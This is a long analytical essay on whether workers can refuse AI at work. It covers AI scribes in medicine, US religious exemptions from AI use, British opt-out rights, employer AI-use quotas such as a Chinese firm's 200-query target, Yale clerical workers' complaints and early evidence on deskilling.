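The main attraction of AI scribes is relief from paperwork. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a trial in which Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with doctors' usual methods. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but also produced clinically significant inaccuracies. A doctor who declines a scribe may therefore avoid some errors in her notes but find her work more tiring.

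A physician who declines an AI scribe may also bring in less money. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. Adopters gained 1.81 relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price medical services. At roughly $33 a unit and 48 working weeks, that is about $2,900 a year before the cost of the software. A doctor with $100,000 in Medicare fees lost about the same amount to the 3% cut, but here the difference arose without a government penalty. The physicians chose whether to adopt, so some of the gain may reflect other differences between the groups, although the two had followed similar trends beforehand.

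*Policy brief*, an article on scribes and medical billing, argues that vendors increasingly sell the tools as a way to raise revenue, because detailed notes can justify higher charges. It also mentions that the company Doximity has released a free scribe. Cost is a much weaker reason for a small practice to refuse a free scribe than it was to refuse a $54,000 record system.

A doctor who owns her practice can decline an AI scribe, but whether a doctor employed by a hospital can do so depends on her contract and the hospital's policy. Protections for clinical judgment, such as California's AB 1979, may not help her, because they cover software that advises on care and a scribe only records what happened. More than half of the physicians in the productivity study had not adopted a scribe, which suggests that many could still say no, though some may not have had access to one. Lewis (2026) predicts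 in an opinion piece, *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, that this will change, but does not report an actual mandate.

Refusal may also become harder to define. *Beyond human ears* notes that the major vendors of electronic records have built AI note-taking into their systems, so a doctor who accepted electronic records years ago may find that the system now includes a scribe. Physicians in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* wanted their scribe to take on more tasks, such as suggesting medications and drafting replies to patients. One wanted to "fight the insurance companies' AIs with our AI", which resembles the arms race the recruiters described. A right to refuse "AI scribes" might not cover a tool that does these additional tasks.

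Doctors who use scribes might also have to see more patients. In the productivity study, adopters had 0.80 more consultations a week than nonadopters. It is unclear from this figure whether clinics scheduled the extra consultations or doctors offered them. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. The scribe cut documentation from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the total time per patient did not change significantly (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it). Clinicians instead spent more of the consultation looking at the patient.

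Even if that half-minute were a real saving, it would let a clinician see only about 4% more patients, too few to make a doctor who refused a scribe miss a quota like the one in the earlier example. But *Beyond human ears* cites another study in which 45 clinicians saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. If an appointment takes 20 minutes including paperwork, and a clinic fills all the saved time with more appointments, each clinician who uses a scribe could see 15% more patients. A doctor who refused would then miss the quota once about 74% of her colleagues used a scribe.

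Patients may do more than any contract to preserve note-taking without AI. Some will not want to be recorded by an AI scribe, and several American states forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it consents. As long as patients can refuse, a clinic needs doctors who can write notes themselves. However, none of the 39 patients Tan and Heng surveyed expressed discomfort with the scribe, so a clinic might not need many such doctors.

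## Rights that each worker must claim alone

A doctor who owns her practice can keep paper charts without asking anyone, but an employee who wants to avoid AI usually needs her employer's agreement. If no union bargains for her, she has to get it herself. Two Americans got this agreement in 2026 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires employers to accommodate workers' religious beliefs unless doing so would cause undue hardship. British workers also exercise two older rights individually. Shop workers can refuse to work on Sundays, and most workers can opt out of the legal limit of 48 hours' work a week.

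### Two exemptions from AI

*Don't Want to Use AI at Work?* (Prada, 2026) describes the case of Erin Maus, a software engineer at a large technology and entertainment company in North Carolina. Maus belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religion with no fixed creed. In April 2026 she asked for an exemption from using AI, citing its effects on the environment and on jobs, and her employer granted it in mid-May. She now writes and reviews code by hand, and says she finished her work as quickly as a colleague who used AI.

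Her case helped inspire David Durman's request to the University of Kentucky. Durman is a humanist whose beliefs don't involve a god. *A Win for the Human(ist)s* (Yona, 2026) explains that American law does not limit religious protection to beliefs that involve one. Durman wrote in his letter that substituting machine processing for personal responsibility conflicted with his duty to put human dignity first, according to *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). University officials met Durman and a lawyer from the American Humanist Association to discuss whether his views were sincere. They approved the request about a month after he made it, according to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

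The exemption excuses Durman from personally using AI to do his work, but he may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it, and submit documents through websites that include it. The exemption also may not be permanent. Mollman reports that a university spokesperson said the university may review exemptions as technology and job duties change.

HR Dive (2026) describes another request to opt out, from a film and video worker who said his religion forbade him to work on projects with AI-generated imagery. His employer was still working out whether his objection covered ordinary tools that enhance a picture automatically, and whether he had used such tools before.

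There don't yet seem to be any public lawsuits over a refused exemption from AI. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* (2026), a law firm's guide from June, says no appeals court had directly ruled on such a case. Two successful requests can't show how often employers refuse, because a worker who is refused and quietly gives in is unlikely to make the news.

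### Belief and conflict

The worker must first have a sincere religious belief. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) tells employers to assume sincerity unless they have objective evidence against it. As an example of such evidence, Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, describe an employee who complains about having to learn an AI tool, hears that it is mandatory, and only then mentions religion. They add that an employer might ask questions if the employee used AI to write the request.

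The religious belief behind an objection can be unusual. A coal miner in West Virginia refused to use a hand scanner that recorded his working hours because he thought it would mark him as a follower of the Antichrist. He said his employer forced him to quit. The EEOC sued on his behalf, and in 2015 a jury awarded over half a million dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026).

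But the belief must be religious, or a moral conviction that plays a similar role in the person's life. Political opinions, economic views and personal preferences don't count. Maus and Durman both mentioned AI's environmental harm, and each could connect this worry to an established system of belief. A colleague who shared the worry but couldn't make that connection might get no accommodation. Solowey and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend treating a mixture of religious and secular reasons as religious, so a worker who can describe her ethics in the right terms has an advantage.

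The belief must also conflict with something the job requires. Durman's own university won a case on this point against a former employee who objected to its policy that staff be vaccinated against Covid or tested for it. A federal appeals court held that she had not shown any conflict between the policy and her religion, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *DeVore v. University of KY Bd. of Trs* (2024). In that court, a worker normally also has to show that the employer disciplined or dismissed her for not complying.

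Durman probably couldn't have met this part of the test, because nobody had required him to use AI. If the university had turned him down, he might have had to wait for a usage mandate, disobey it and be penalized before he could sue. His success therefore shows that one employer was willing to agree more than it shows what a court would order. FordHarrison says it is unclear how courts would treat jobs where employers encourage AI but don't require it.

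### Undue hardship

An employer can still refuse a sincere request if granting it would cause "undue hardship". The Supreme Court redefined that term in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a Christian mail carrier who would not deliver packages on Sundays. Many lower courts had let employers refuse any request that cost more than a trivial amount. The Court held that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", taking into account the employer's size and operating costs. Resentment among coworkers isn't enough unless it affects the business.

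The new standard helps workers who object to AI, especially at large employers. An employer also has to consider alternatives, such as reassigning the worker's AI tasks and giving her other work in exchange. FordHarrison warns employers that courts may not accept a general statement that AI is "efficient". Solowey and colleagues advise a company to measure how much efficiency it would lose.

Exempting a worker from using AI may greatly reduce productivity. Solowey and colleagues suggest that a company might not have to let a paralegal summarize corporate filings without AI if this took four times as long. Evan Peña, an employment lawyer, told HR Dive that if one customer service worker completes 40 requests a day with AI and an exempt colleague completes three, this could raise the question of whether the colleague is really doing the job.

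Both examples imply that the right weakens as AI improves. No court seems to have said so, but lawyers expect it. Michael Steinberg told Bloomberg Government that an accommodation that is reasonable for an employer today may not be a year from now. In the same article, Whittney Barth, a scholar of law and religion at Emory University, said an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only occasionally. That makes Maus's exemption look more fragile than Durman's, although Maus says she has kept up so far.

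### How much one refuser costs

The right weakens at a rate that depends on the employer's size. Suppose everyone in an office earns $80,000 a year, AI is free, and staff who use it produce twice as much as staff who don't. The employer could then make up for an exempt worker's lower output by hiring another AI user half-time for $40,000. If AI multiplies output by *s*, one exemption costs $80,000 × (1 − 1/*s*) a year.

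| Output with AI, compared with unaided work | Annual cost of one exemption |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $7,300 |
| 1.3 times | $18,500 |
| 2 times | $40,000 |
| 4 times | $60,000 |
| 13.3 times (40 requests against 3) | $74,000 |

As AI improves, the cost of exempting one worker rises quickly at first but never exceeds one salary. In an office of ten, $40,000 is 5% of the payroll. At an employer the size of the University of Kentucky, with about 33,000 employees, it would be less than 0.002%. If courts literally compared the cost with the whole business, a big employer could hardly ever show that one exemption was a substantial cost.

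Courts may not take it that literally. A court could agree with Peña that someone who completes three requests a day isn't doing the job, and then the employer's size would matter much less. The calculation also leaves out delays for colleagues waiting on the refuser's work, and clients whose contracts require AI. An employer may also be able to count the combined burden of similar exemptions, as the EEOC's guidance on Covid vaccination allowed. A thousand exemptions at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, so the right is probably safest while few people claim it.

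### Colleagues who refuse for other reasons

If some workers without a religious objection avoid AI and still do their jobs, a jury may wonder why the employer couldn't let a religious colleague do the same. Similar evidence in the hand-scanner case showed that the mine had let two workers with injured hands enter their numbers on a keypad instead of scanning.

A voluntary AI policy strengthens a worker's religious claim while the policy lasts, because an employer with many staff who rarely or never use AI would struggle to argue that one more would cause hardship. A Gallup poll cited by Osmonbekov found that 52% of American employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year by May 2026, so nearly half used it less often or not at all. This evidence will disappear as those employees take up AI, whether willingly or not.

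The right to request a religious exemption also gives employers a reason to be stricter with everyone else. Solowey and colleagues advise employers to make sure that nobody is quietly avoiding a tool for nonreligious reasons without consequences. A company that followed this advice might start disciplining people it had previously left alone, to protect itself against future requests for religious exemptions.

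### A conscience clause

In *AI's Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace*, Barth (2025) considers whether a law modeled on the protections for health workers who object to abortion could fill gaps in existing law. The best-known of these protections, the federal Church Amendments of the 1970s, cover moral convictions as well as religious beliefs and don't contain Title VII's hardship test. A similar law for AI could cover Durman's secular colleagues, and its protection would not weaken as the tools improved.

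Modeling a right to refuse AI on the abortion conscience laws would also make it more expensive for employers, because nothing in the law would limit the cost. A nurse who objects to abortion can usually do the rest of her job normally, while a claims clerk who objects to AI may object to the way her office does nearly everything. Even a strongly worded law can also be hard for a worker to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist in an abortion could not sue under the Church Amendments herself and had to rely on the government to act.

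### Sunday work in British shops

A shop assistant in Britain can refuse to work on Sundays without giving a reason, whereas the mail carrier in *Groff* had to prove a religious belief. Parliament created this right in 1994, when it let large shops in England and Wales open on Sundays. The right is now in the Employment Rights Act 1996 and covers Scotland too.

A worker whose contract includes Sundays can opt out by giving her employer a signed, dated notice that she objects. She can stop working Sundays three months later. An employer that may need her on Sundays must tell her about this right in writing within two months of hiring her, or the notice period falls to one month. Shop workers hired only for Sundays can't opt out.

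An employer can't refuse a worker's notice opting out of Sunday work on the grounds of cost. If it dismisses her for refusing Sunday work, the dismissal is automatically unfair, even if she has only just started the job. It also can't punish her in smaller ways, such as by denying her a promotion.

The Act bans shops from penalizing a worker for refusing Sunday shifts, but she can still end up with much less pay. The shop doesn't have to pay her for the hours she no longer works or find her other hours, so someone who works four equal shifts a week, including Sunday, may lose a quarter of her wages. A shop may also offer extra money to people who agree to work Sundays, and those who refuse can't complain about missing it.

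Nobody knows exactly how many people use the right to opt out of Sunday work, because workers give their notices to employers and no public body collects them. In a 2015 survey by Usdaw, the shop workers' union, more than half of staff in large stores said they already felt pressure to work Sundays. The union was campaigning against longer Sunday opening at the time, and people who disliked Sunday work may have been more likely to reply. Still, the result suggests that some workers don't feel free to use a right they have held for decades.

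The right to refuse Sunday work has lasted partly because shops can cover the shifts, often by hiring students who want weekend work. Workers who refuse Sundays are as fast as anyone else from Monday to Saturday, and their disadvantage doesn't grow as shop technology improves. Sunday work is also easy to identify, whereas it may be hard to tell whether a spreadsheet with automatic suggestions counts as AI.

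### Signing away the 48-hour week

Britain's Working Time Regulations 1998 limit most workers to an average of 48 hours a week, normally calculated over 17 weeks. The limit applies automatically, but a worker can agree in writing to work longer. She can cancel the agreement with seven days' notice, or up to three months' notice if the agreement requires it. Her employer may not dismiss or mistreat her for refusing to sign.

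Here workers keep the limit unless they choose to give it up, which in principle protects them better than the Sunday rule. But many employers ask them to sign an opt-out. The 2011 Workplace Employment Relations Study, a large, partly government-funded survey, found that about a third of British workplaces had at least one employee who had signed.

That figure doesn't show that a third of workers signed, or that those who did felt forced. Some people want the overtime, and some employers collect signatures as a precaution from staff who rarely work more than 40 hours. The timing of the request to sign is better evidence of pressure. When the European Commission reviewed the rule in 2003, it was concerned that employers often presented the agreement together with the employment contract. Catherine Barnard, Simon Deakin and Richard Hobbs reported similar practices that year in *Opting Out of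 the 48-Hour Week*, which drew on case studies of British employers.

A new recruit asked to opt out of the EU's 48-hour limit on the working week has little reason to argue over a form that may never affect her, and she has to avoid seeming difficult. The ban on retaliation doesn't help her much, because it protects only workers, and an employer may not hire an applicant who refuses to sign. In 2004 the European Commission proposed making these agreements void if workers signed them along with their contracts or during probation. The European Parliament wanted to abolish the opt-out, but several governments wanted to keep it, and the talks collapsed in 2009.

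A law that let workers refuse AI unless they had agreed to use it could fail in the same way. Employers would add a consent form to the paperwork for new staff, and within a few years most people might have signed it. The law would be harder to get around if it made consent invalid during, say, the first six months of a job and let workers withdraw it at any time. Even then, a worker who withdrew her consent would be telling her manager that she had changed her mind about something her colleagues still accepted.

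### What makes an individual right usable

The three rights differ in what a worker has to do and in what she has to prove.

| | Religious exemption from AI (US) | Sunday shop work (Britain) | 48-hour limit (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the worker does nothing | She follows the employer's rules on AI | She works Sundays if her contract says so | The limit protects her |
| Who has to act | She asks and explains her belief | She gives notice, without a reason | The employer asks her to sign |
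| Can the employer refuse because of cost? | Yes, if the cost is substantial | No | No |
| Does the ban on retaliation cover applicants? | Yes | No | No |
| Who must prove why the employer mistreated her? | Mostly the worker | The employer | The employer |

The default seems to matter less than whether a worker has to choose in front of someone who is deciding whether to hire or promote her. The 48-hour week has the default most favorable to workers, but employers have found it easy to change with a form.

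A worker who claims any of these rights has to identify herself, whereas New York's printers could vote against a contract in secret by dropping a marble in a box. Under Title VII she must also reveal beliefs she might rather keep private. An employer could reduce the pressure on her by having a separate office handle requests, as the University of Kentucky did, and by telling her manager only what work she will do differently. Her manager may still guess why, particularly if most of her colleagues advertise their skill with AI.

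A ban on retaliation protects workers only if they can prove retaliation. HR Dive reports that the EEOC has sued Apple, alleging that a store manager refused to give a Jewish employee of 16 years Fridays and Saturdays off for the Sabbath, and later fired him on the pretext that he had broken the grooming policy. If the allegation is true, it shows how an employer can hide its real reason for firing someone. An American worker who claims retaliation under Title VII generally has to show that the employer would not have punished her if she hadn't complained. Some courts have also doubted that merely asking for a religious accommodation counts as a protected complaint.

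A worker seeking a religious accommodation may get help from the EEOC, which sometimes sues on a worker's behalf, much as a union takes a member's case to arbitration. The agency's June 2026 enforcement plan listed religious accommodation among its chair's priorities, but a new chair could choose others, and the agency can pursue only a small share of the complaints it receives.

British law helps workers by requiring the employer to show why it acted. This works well for Sunday work, because a shop that suddenly disciplines a good employee after she opts out may have trouble giving another explanation. It would work less well for AI. If a worker who refuses to use AI completes 20 cases a week while her colleagues complete 40, her employer can cite her lower output as the reason for denying her a promotion, and that may be the real reason. Shifting the burden of proof to the employer would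 help only if the law also barred the employer from holding the output she lost by refusing against her.

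## How optional AI use becomes required

David Durman worried that AI use at the University of Kentucky might not stay optional. Other employers have already made it close to a requirement, and not always through a direct order like Coinbase's. Some set a minimum number of uses. Others grade staff on AI, hire people who are good at it, or take work and help away from those who don't use it. An opt-out right works best against a direct order and much less well against gradual changes, because nobody may ever actually tell a worker to use AI.

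### A target of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies a large Chinese medical-device company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. On March 1, 2025, the company gave its roughly 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to write a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

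The chief executive's office then ordered all of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a formal warning. Those who kept missing it were fined RMB 200 (about $28), around 2% of average monthly pay.

The order got many more people to try the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1% had used it at least once. But many seem to have been aiming for the required number of queries. Of the employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Use also surged as the monthly deadline approached. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% either repeated, word for word, one of the employee's earlier queries that month or had nothing to do with work. They judged relevance to work with an AI classifier, which agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 1,000 queries.

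Three months into the mandate, about 41% of employees had apparently never used the assistant. The small fine may help explain this. It was 2% of monthly pay, which an average employee earns in about three and a half hours of a 176-hour month. If she had no use for the assistant and spent more than about a minute on each query, making 200 queries would take more of her time than the fine was worth. As with the Medicare cuts for doctors who kept paper charts, she could lose less by accepting the penalty than by complying. She could lose even less by pasting in the same question repeatedly. The formal warning may have worried people more than the money, however.

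The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some other employers have set similar targets, requiring staff to use a set number of tokens (the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and bill for use) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the Post's article, in which Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University points out that people can use a lot of tokens "without creating a lot of value". A report he co-wrote found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to comply mindlessly, which took less than three months at MedTech.

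### What happened when branches cut the target

In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 after branches reported that employees found it too time-consuming. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as only a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the lower target that month, eight more did so by December, and 15 enforced the old target for the rest of the year.

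| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The confusion over the memo let Gong and colleagues measure the effect of the lower target. They compared changes in employees' behavior at branches that had switched with changes over the same months at branches that hadn't, much as Adler-Milstein and Jha did with hospitals.

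By this measure, the lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task, and the number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales per person rose 7% among the more than 500 salespeople, the only employees whose individual output Gong and colleagues could observe.

Sales and AI use had followed similar paths in the two groups of branches before the switch, which makes the comparison more convincing. Employees in the branches that later switched were already submitting more queries, 88 a month against 67 elsewhere, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The sales estimate is less certain than the estimates of AI use because the salespeople worked in only eight branches. The true sales gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

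A gain of 7% is also surprisingly large. Even if each query took five minutes, submitting 29 fewer would save less than two and a half hours, or about 1.4% of a working month. Heavy users of the assistant would have saved more than the average. The saved time may also have been more useful at the end of the month, when employees had been rushing to finish their queries and salespeople may have been trying to close deals. But saved time probably can't account for the whole increase.

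The study compares two mandates. The company introduced the original target everywhere at once, so we can't tell how the salespeople would have done if AI use had stayed optional. The study is good evidence that requiring more use can make results worse, but it doesn't show whether the best target is 100, 50 or none at all.

### Three weeks of compulsory use

An experiment at an online education company in China compared requiring staff to use AI with letting them choose. The company had an AI tool that suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class. Sales staff used it for only about 20% of prospects, mostly the less promising ones. Researchers divided 171 sales employees into three groups for three weeks. They required one group to use the tool, barred another from using it, and let the third choose.

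CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* reports that an AI tool turned prospects into customers about as well as staff did without it, and with much less effort. Employees who had been forced to use the tool were more likely to keep using it afterwards, especially if their results had improved during the three weeks of forced use.

This gives some support to the idea that employers could ask reluctant workers to try a tool before they decide. The staff could choose again at the end, and those who had done well with the tool used it most. But three weeks of sales is a noisy measure, and an employee who got lucky might have given the tool too much credit.

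Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* presents the experiment as a case for mandates, but a three-week trial is a much smaller imposition than a permanent rule. The requirement was also harder to fake than MedTech's, because staff had to use the tool on the task itself, while MedTech's employees could reach 200 by asking about anything.

### Grading AI use

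An employer can also pressure staff without setting a minimum, by taking AI use into account in performance reviews. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that the cybersecurity company Mimecast does this. About half of its employees have set themselves "AI growth goals", such as earning a certificate in AI skills, and AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use.

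Tim Seamans, who leads Mimecast's AI adoption, says the company rewards people for the value they create, not for how much they use AI. But he says employees who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide targets that don't mention AI, but he considers these targets "almost unachievable" unless staff redesign their work around AI.

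An employee who declined AI at a company like this wouldn't break any rule, but she could still get a poor rating. A contract clause that bars an employer from requiring AI may not cover ratings. How far she fell behind would depend on how her colleagues used AI. Seamans estimates that adding AI to existing work improves it by 10 to 15%, which in the earlier quota example would leave someone who refused AI at or just below the minimum. He expects tenfold gains from reorganizing the work. If that happened, her colleagues would be doing a different job, and work done the old way might no longer fit in.

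Company goals can have a similar effect. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that every department would have a corporate goal the following year to be more productive with AI, and that each member of her team had to look for ways to use it more. Another said her company had decided to train everyone who joined her team to use its AI system. Neither described a penalty for refusing, but a recruiter with a goal like the first one who refused to use AI would have had little progress to report at the end of the year.

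Workers who do use AI may also be penalized for it. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the report's quality. Supervisors trusted employees 68% of the time if they hadn't used AI and 24% if they had, and the effect appeared even at workplaces that encourage AI. The freelancers in Almog's experiment, who followed AI advice less often when an evaluator could see it, seem to have had good reason to do so. A worker at a company that grades employees on AI use could therefore get a lower rating for refusing AI or lose her manager's trust for using it.

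### The Yale union's account

AI can also become hard to avoid while the official policy stays the same. This is the main complaint in *Artificial University*, an October 2026 report by Local 34-UNITE HERE, which represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. Yale committed $150 million to AI in 2024 and launched Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to ChatGPT and other models. One worker in the fundraising office, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, says that by April 2025 using AI was "a mandatory and non-negotiable part of my job".

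Yale maintains that AI use is "voluntary", according to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026). That could be true even if a manager in one of its offices has a strict rule on AI, because the university itself may have none. In that case, a worker's freedom to decline depends on her manager.

The union had reasons to portray Yale badly. It published the report during contract negotiations, and it has filed a grievance claiming that Yale didn't give the required 90 days' notice before introducing technology that could substantially alter members' work. The report also relies heavily on the experiences of a few workers. In a March 2025 survey of members, 29% of 2,455 respondents said their departments used AI or automation, but that question didn't cover pressure to use them.

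The job advertisements are easier to check than private conversations. According to the anonymous worker, an advertisement for a union position in her department asked for a candidate who "successfully engages with the university's AI platforms to enhance productivity". A voluntary policy doesn't help an applicant who would rather not use AI, because applicants face the choice while they are trying to get hired, as they do with the opt-out from Britain's 48-hour week.

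Hiring criteria can also change a workplace while everyone there remains free to decline AI. Suppose a tenth of a department's staff leave each year, regardless of tenure, and the department replaces each of them with someone fluent in AI. After five years, about 41% of the staff will have been hired this way. The policy may still call AI optional, but fewer people will work without it, and a manager may find it harder to see why anyone should.

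### When work and help move elsewhere

Tamera Sternberger, a program coordinator in Yale's fundraising office, used to draft and revise large email campaigns to donors, which often took several weeks. She told Deminne that this writing had been at least half of her job, and that since fall 2025 her managers have done almost all of it with AI. She now spends her days on event logistics, such as moving equipment and setting up rooms.

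Sternberger lost her writing tasks because other people used AI, so a right to refuse AI herself would not have protected them. Her position is a little like that of the Chicago Sun-Times printers who ended up in door-to-door sales. To protect someone like her, a contract would have to cover her tasks as well as her own use of AI, for example by requiring the employer to bargain before moving a large part of a job to AI.

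Refusing to use AI is also harder when colleagues stop giving the help they used to give. Dana Greene, a senior administrative assistant in Yale's School of Public Health, had to attend an AI training session in October 2025. She says that afterwards, at about every second team meeting, her manager encouraged staff to use AI. When Greene had a question about the university's travel rules, her manager told her to ask Clarity, an AI tool, first. Even if Greene did all her own work without AI, she could still have to use it to get an answer that a person used to provide. The union Local 34-UNITE HERE asks who would be responsible if a worker made an expensive booking because Clarity gave a wrong answer.

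This is a mild failure of the third test, whether the older method stays workable. It would also be easy to fix, because a manager can answer a question about travel in a few minutes, whereas a newspaper could hardly have kept a whole Linotype department running for one reluctant printer. An opt-out clause could include the right to ask a person.

Unfilled jobs are a harder problem. One union member told a rally that she was doing three people's work because Yale had not replaced colleagues who left, and that she felt constant pressure to use Clarity to cope. The union calls this "passive automation" and points out that its membership has fallen by about 4% since April 2025, when it stood at 4,112. Yale also paused hiring in 2025 as it prepared for a higher federal tax on its endowment, so AI may explain only a small part of the decline. Whatever the cause, someone left with three people's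 work may feel unable to refuse anything that might speed it up.

### How many workers face a mandate

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of workers whose employers require them to use AI. *Why People Create AI Workslop and How to Stop It* (2026), an article about careless AI-generated work, says that leaders are mandating broad and rapid use, but the figure it gives is for encouragement. In that figure, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without much detail, which could mean anything from a friendly email to the repeated reminders Greene described. A survey that asked directly about mandates would also be hard to interpret, since Yale's administration and the anonymous fundraiser would give different answers about the same office.

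The surveys are more informative about resistance. Korn Ferry's *The One AI Holdout* (2026) cites one in which 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to pushing back. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey in which many employees refused to use AI tools and some tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, helped produce that survey and may benefit if executives think resistance is a problem at their companies.

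Still, the results fit with what happened at MedTech, where many employees avoided the assistant entirely or fed it repeated questions. People who do this are refusing AI without a right to do so. If their employers gave them that right and hardly anyone used it, the reason probably wouldn't be a lack of interest. Secret refusal also gives the employer a false picture of how the technology is working, which open refusal would not.

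### Competition, or belief in competition

Managers who push AI often say they have to keep up with rivals. Korn Ferry, a consulting firm, calls AI a "competitive necessity" for leaders, and *Why People Create AI Workslop and How to Stop It* says boards increasingly hope AI will keep their companies competitive. One chief executive told Surati and colleagues that avoiding AI could immediately make her company "less competitive". But managers would say this whether they were already losing customers to rivals or only expected to. To tell actual competitive pressure from a belief in it, we have to look at what happens to employers that require more or less AI use.

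MedTech seems to have required employees to use AI because it assumed use was good in itself, rather than because of competition. If competition had forced the company to demand 200 queries a month, the branches that relaxed the rule should have lost sales, but they gained them. Headquarters introduced the target because few people were using the assistant, and lowered it because employees complained, without first looking at what they were asking the assistant. The assumption may have been partly right, since the first 100 queries could have helped.

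Yale's clerical offices face very little ordinary competitive pressure. The university competes for students, professors and donors, but few of them would go elsewhere because its staff took longer to book travel. Yale had other reasons to want staff to use AI, such as saving on salaries or getting some benefit from its $150 million commitment. If the union's account is broadly accurate, an employer can make AI hard to refuse even without pressure from competitors.

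Competitive pressure is easier to see in recruiting, where recruiters are in an arms race with job seekers regardless of what managers believe about AI. It is less clear that AI is a good response, since some recruiters described higher turnover among the people they placed.

A mistaken belief could last a long time, because managers often get poor information. The share of MedTech's employees who had tried the assistant quadrupled within three months of the order, and a manager who saw only that figure would have thought the mandate was a great success. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that some employees also lie about how much AI has helped them. And the people who set the rules tend to be enthusiasts. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of employer reviews on Glassdoor, in which people at director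 level and above were among those who described AI most positively. They may know something their staff don't, or they may see fewer of the tools' mistakes.

Companies can also mislead one another by copying each other's AI mandates. Suppose eight of the ten firms in an industry require AI, and the head of the ninth concludes that all eight have found it worthwhile. If six of them were only copying the other two, she is relying on the judgment of two firms. If she then requires AI too, the practice will look even better to the tenth firm.

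Some employers have started to reconsider pushing staff to use more AI. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributes the change to the cost of the tools, and Tangermann describes a chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after employees inundated her with them. A firm that was losing customers because its rivals used more AI would probably not cut back because of the cost, so these changes suggest that at least some of the earlier pressure came from employers' beliefs about AI rather than from competition. But an employer can stop counting queries and still not let employees refuse to use AI. Mimecast, for example, doesn't reward the amount of use, but its employees could still get a lower rating for avoiding AI.

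A better test would randomly assign a company's branches to an AI mandate, encouragement or free choice for a year, then compare their profits. The experiment at the education company came closest. The tool it tested didn't clearly win more customers, but it saved effort. That saving would create competitive pressure only if rivals used it to cut staff or prices.

The answer matters a great deal to people who want to refuse. If an employer is acting on a mistaken belief, it loses little by letting them work without AI, and it might change its mind if it saw better data. If it is responding to real competition, it loses more from their refusal each time the tools improve. The same employer can also move from one situation to the other. MedTech's data end in December 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. A target that wasted salespeople's time in 2025 might help them sell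 more today, and the company would need to repeat the comparison to find out.

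## Whether refusal preserves skill and judgement

MedTech's sales figures show how its staff did with the AI assistant, but not how they would do if it failed or gave bad advice. Some supporters of a right to refuse AI care mostly about such cases. They hope that people who refuse will keep their unaided skill (the ability to do a task, or judge its result, without AI), and that everyone else can fall back on them.

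Refusing AI to preserve skill makes sense only if using AI weakens unaided skill. This could happen in three ways. Experienced workers may get worse from lack of practice. Beginners may never become skilled. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes this as the more awkward problem because companies are already hiring fewer beginners. And people who still have a skill may stop using it to check AI output.

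### Experienced workers

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. If AI caused the whole drop, then in about one in 17 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

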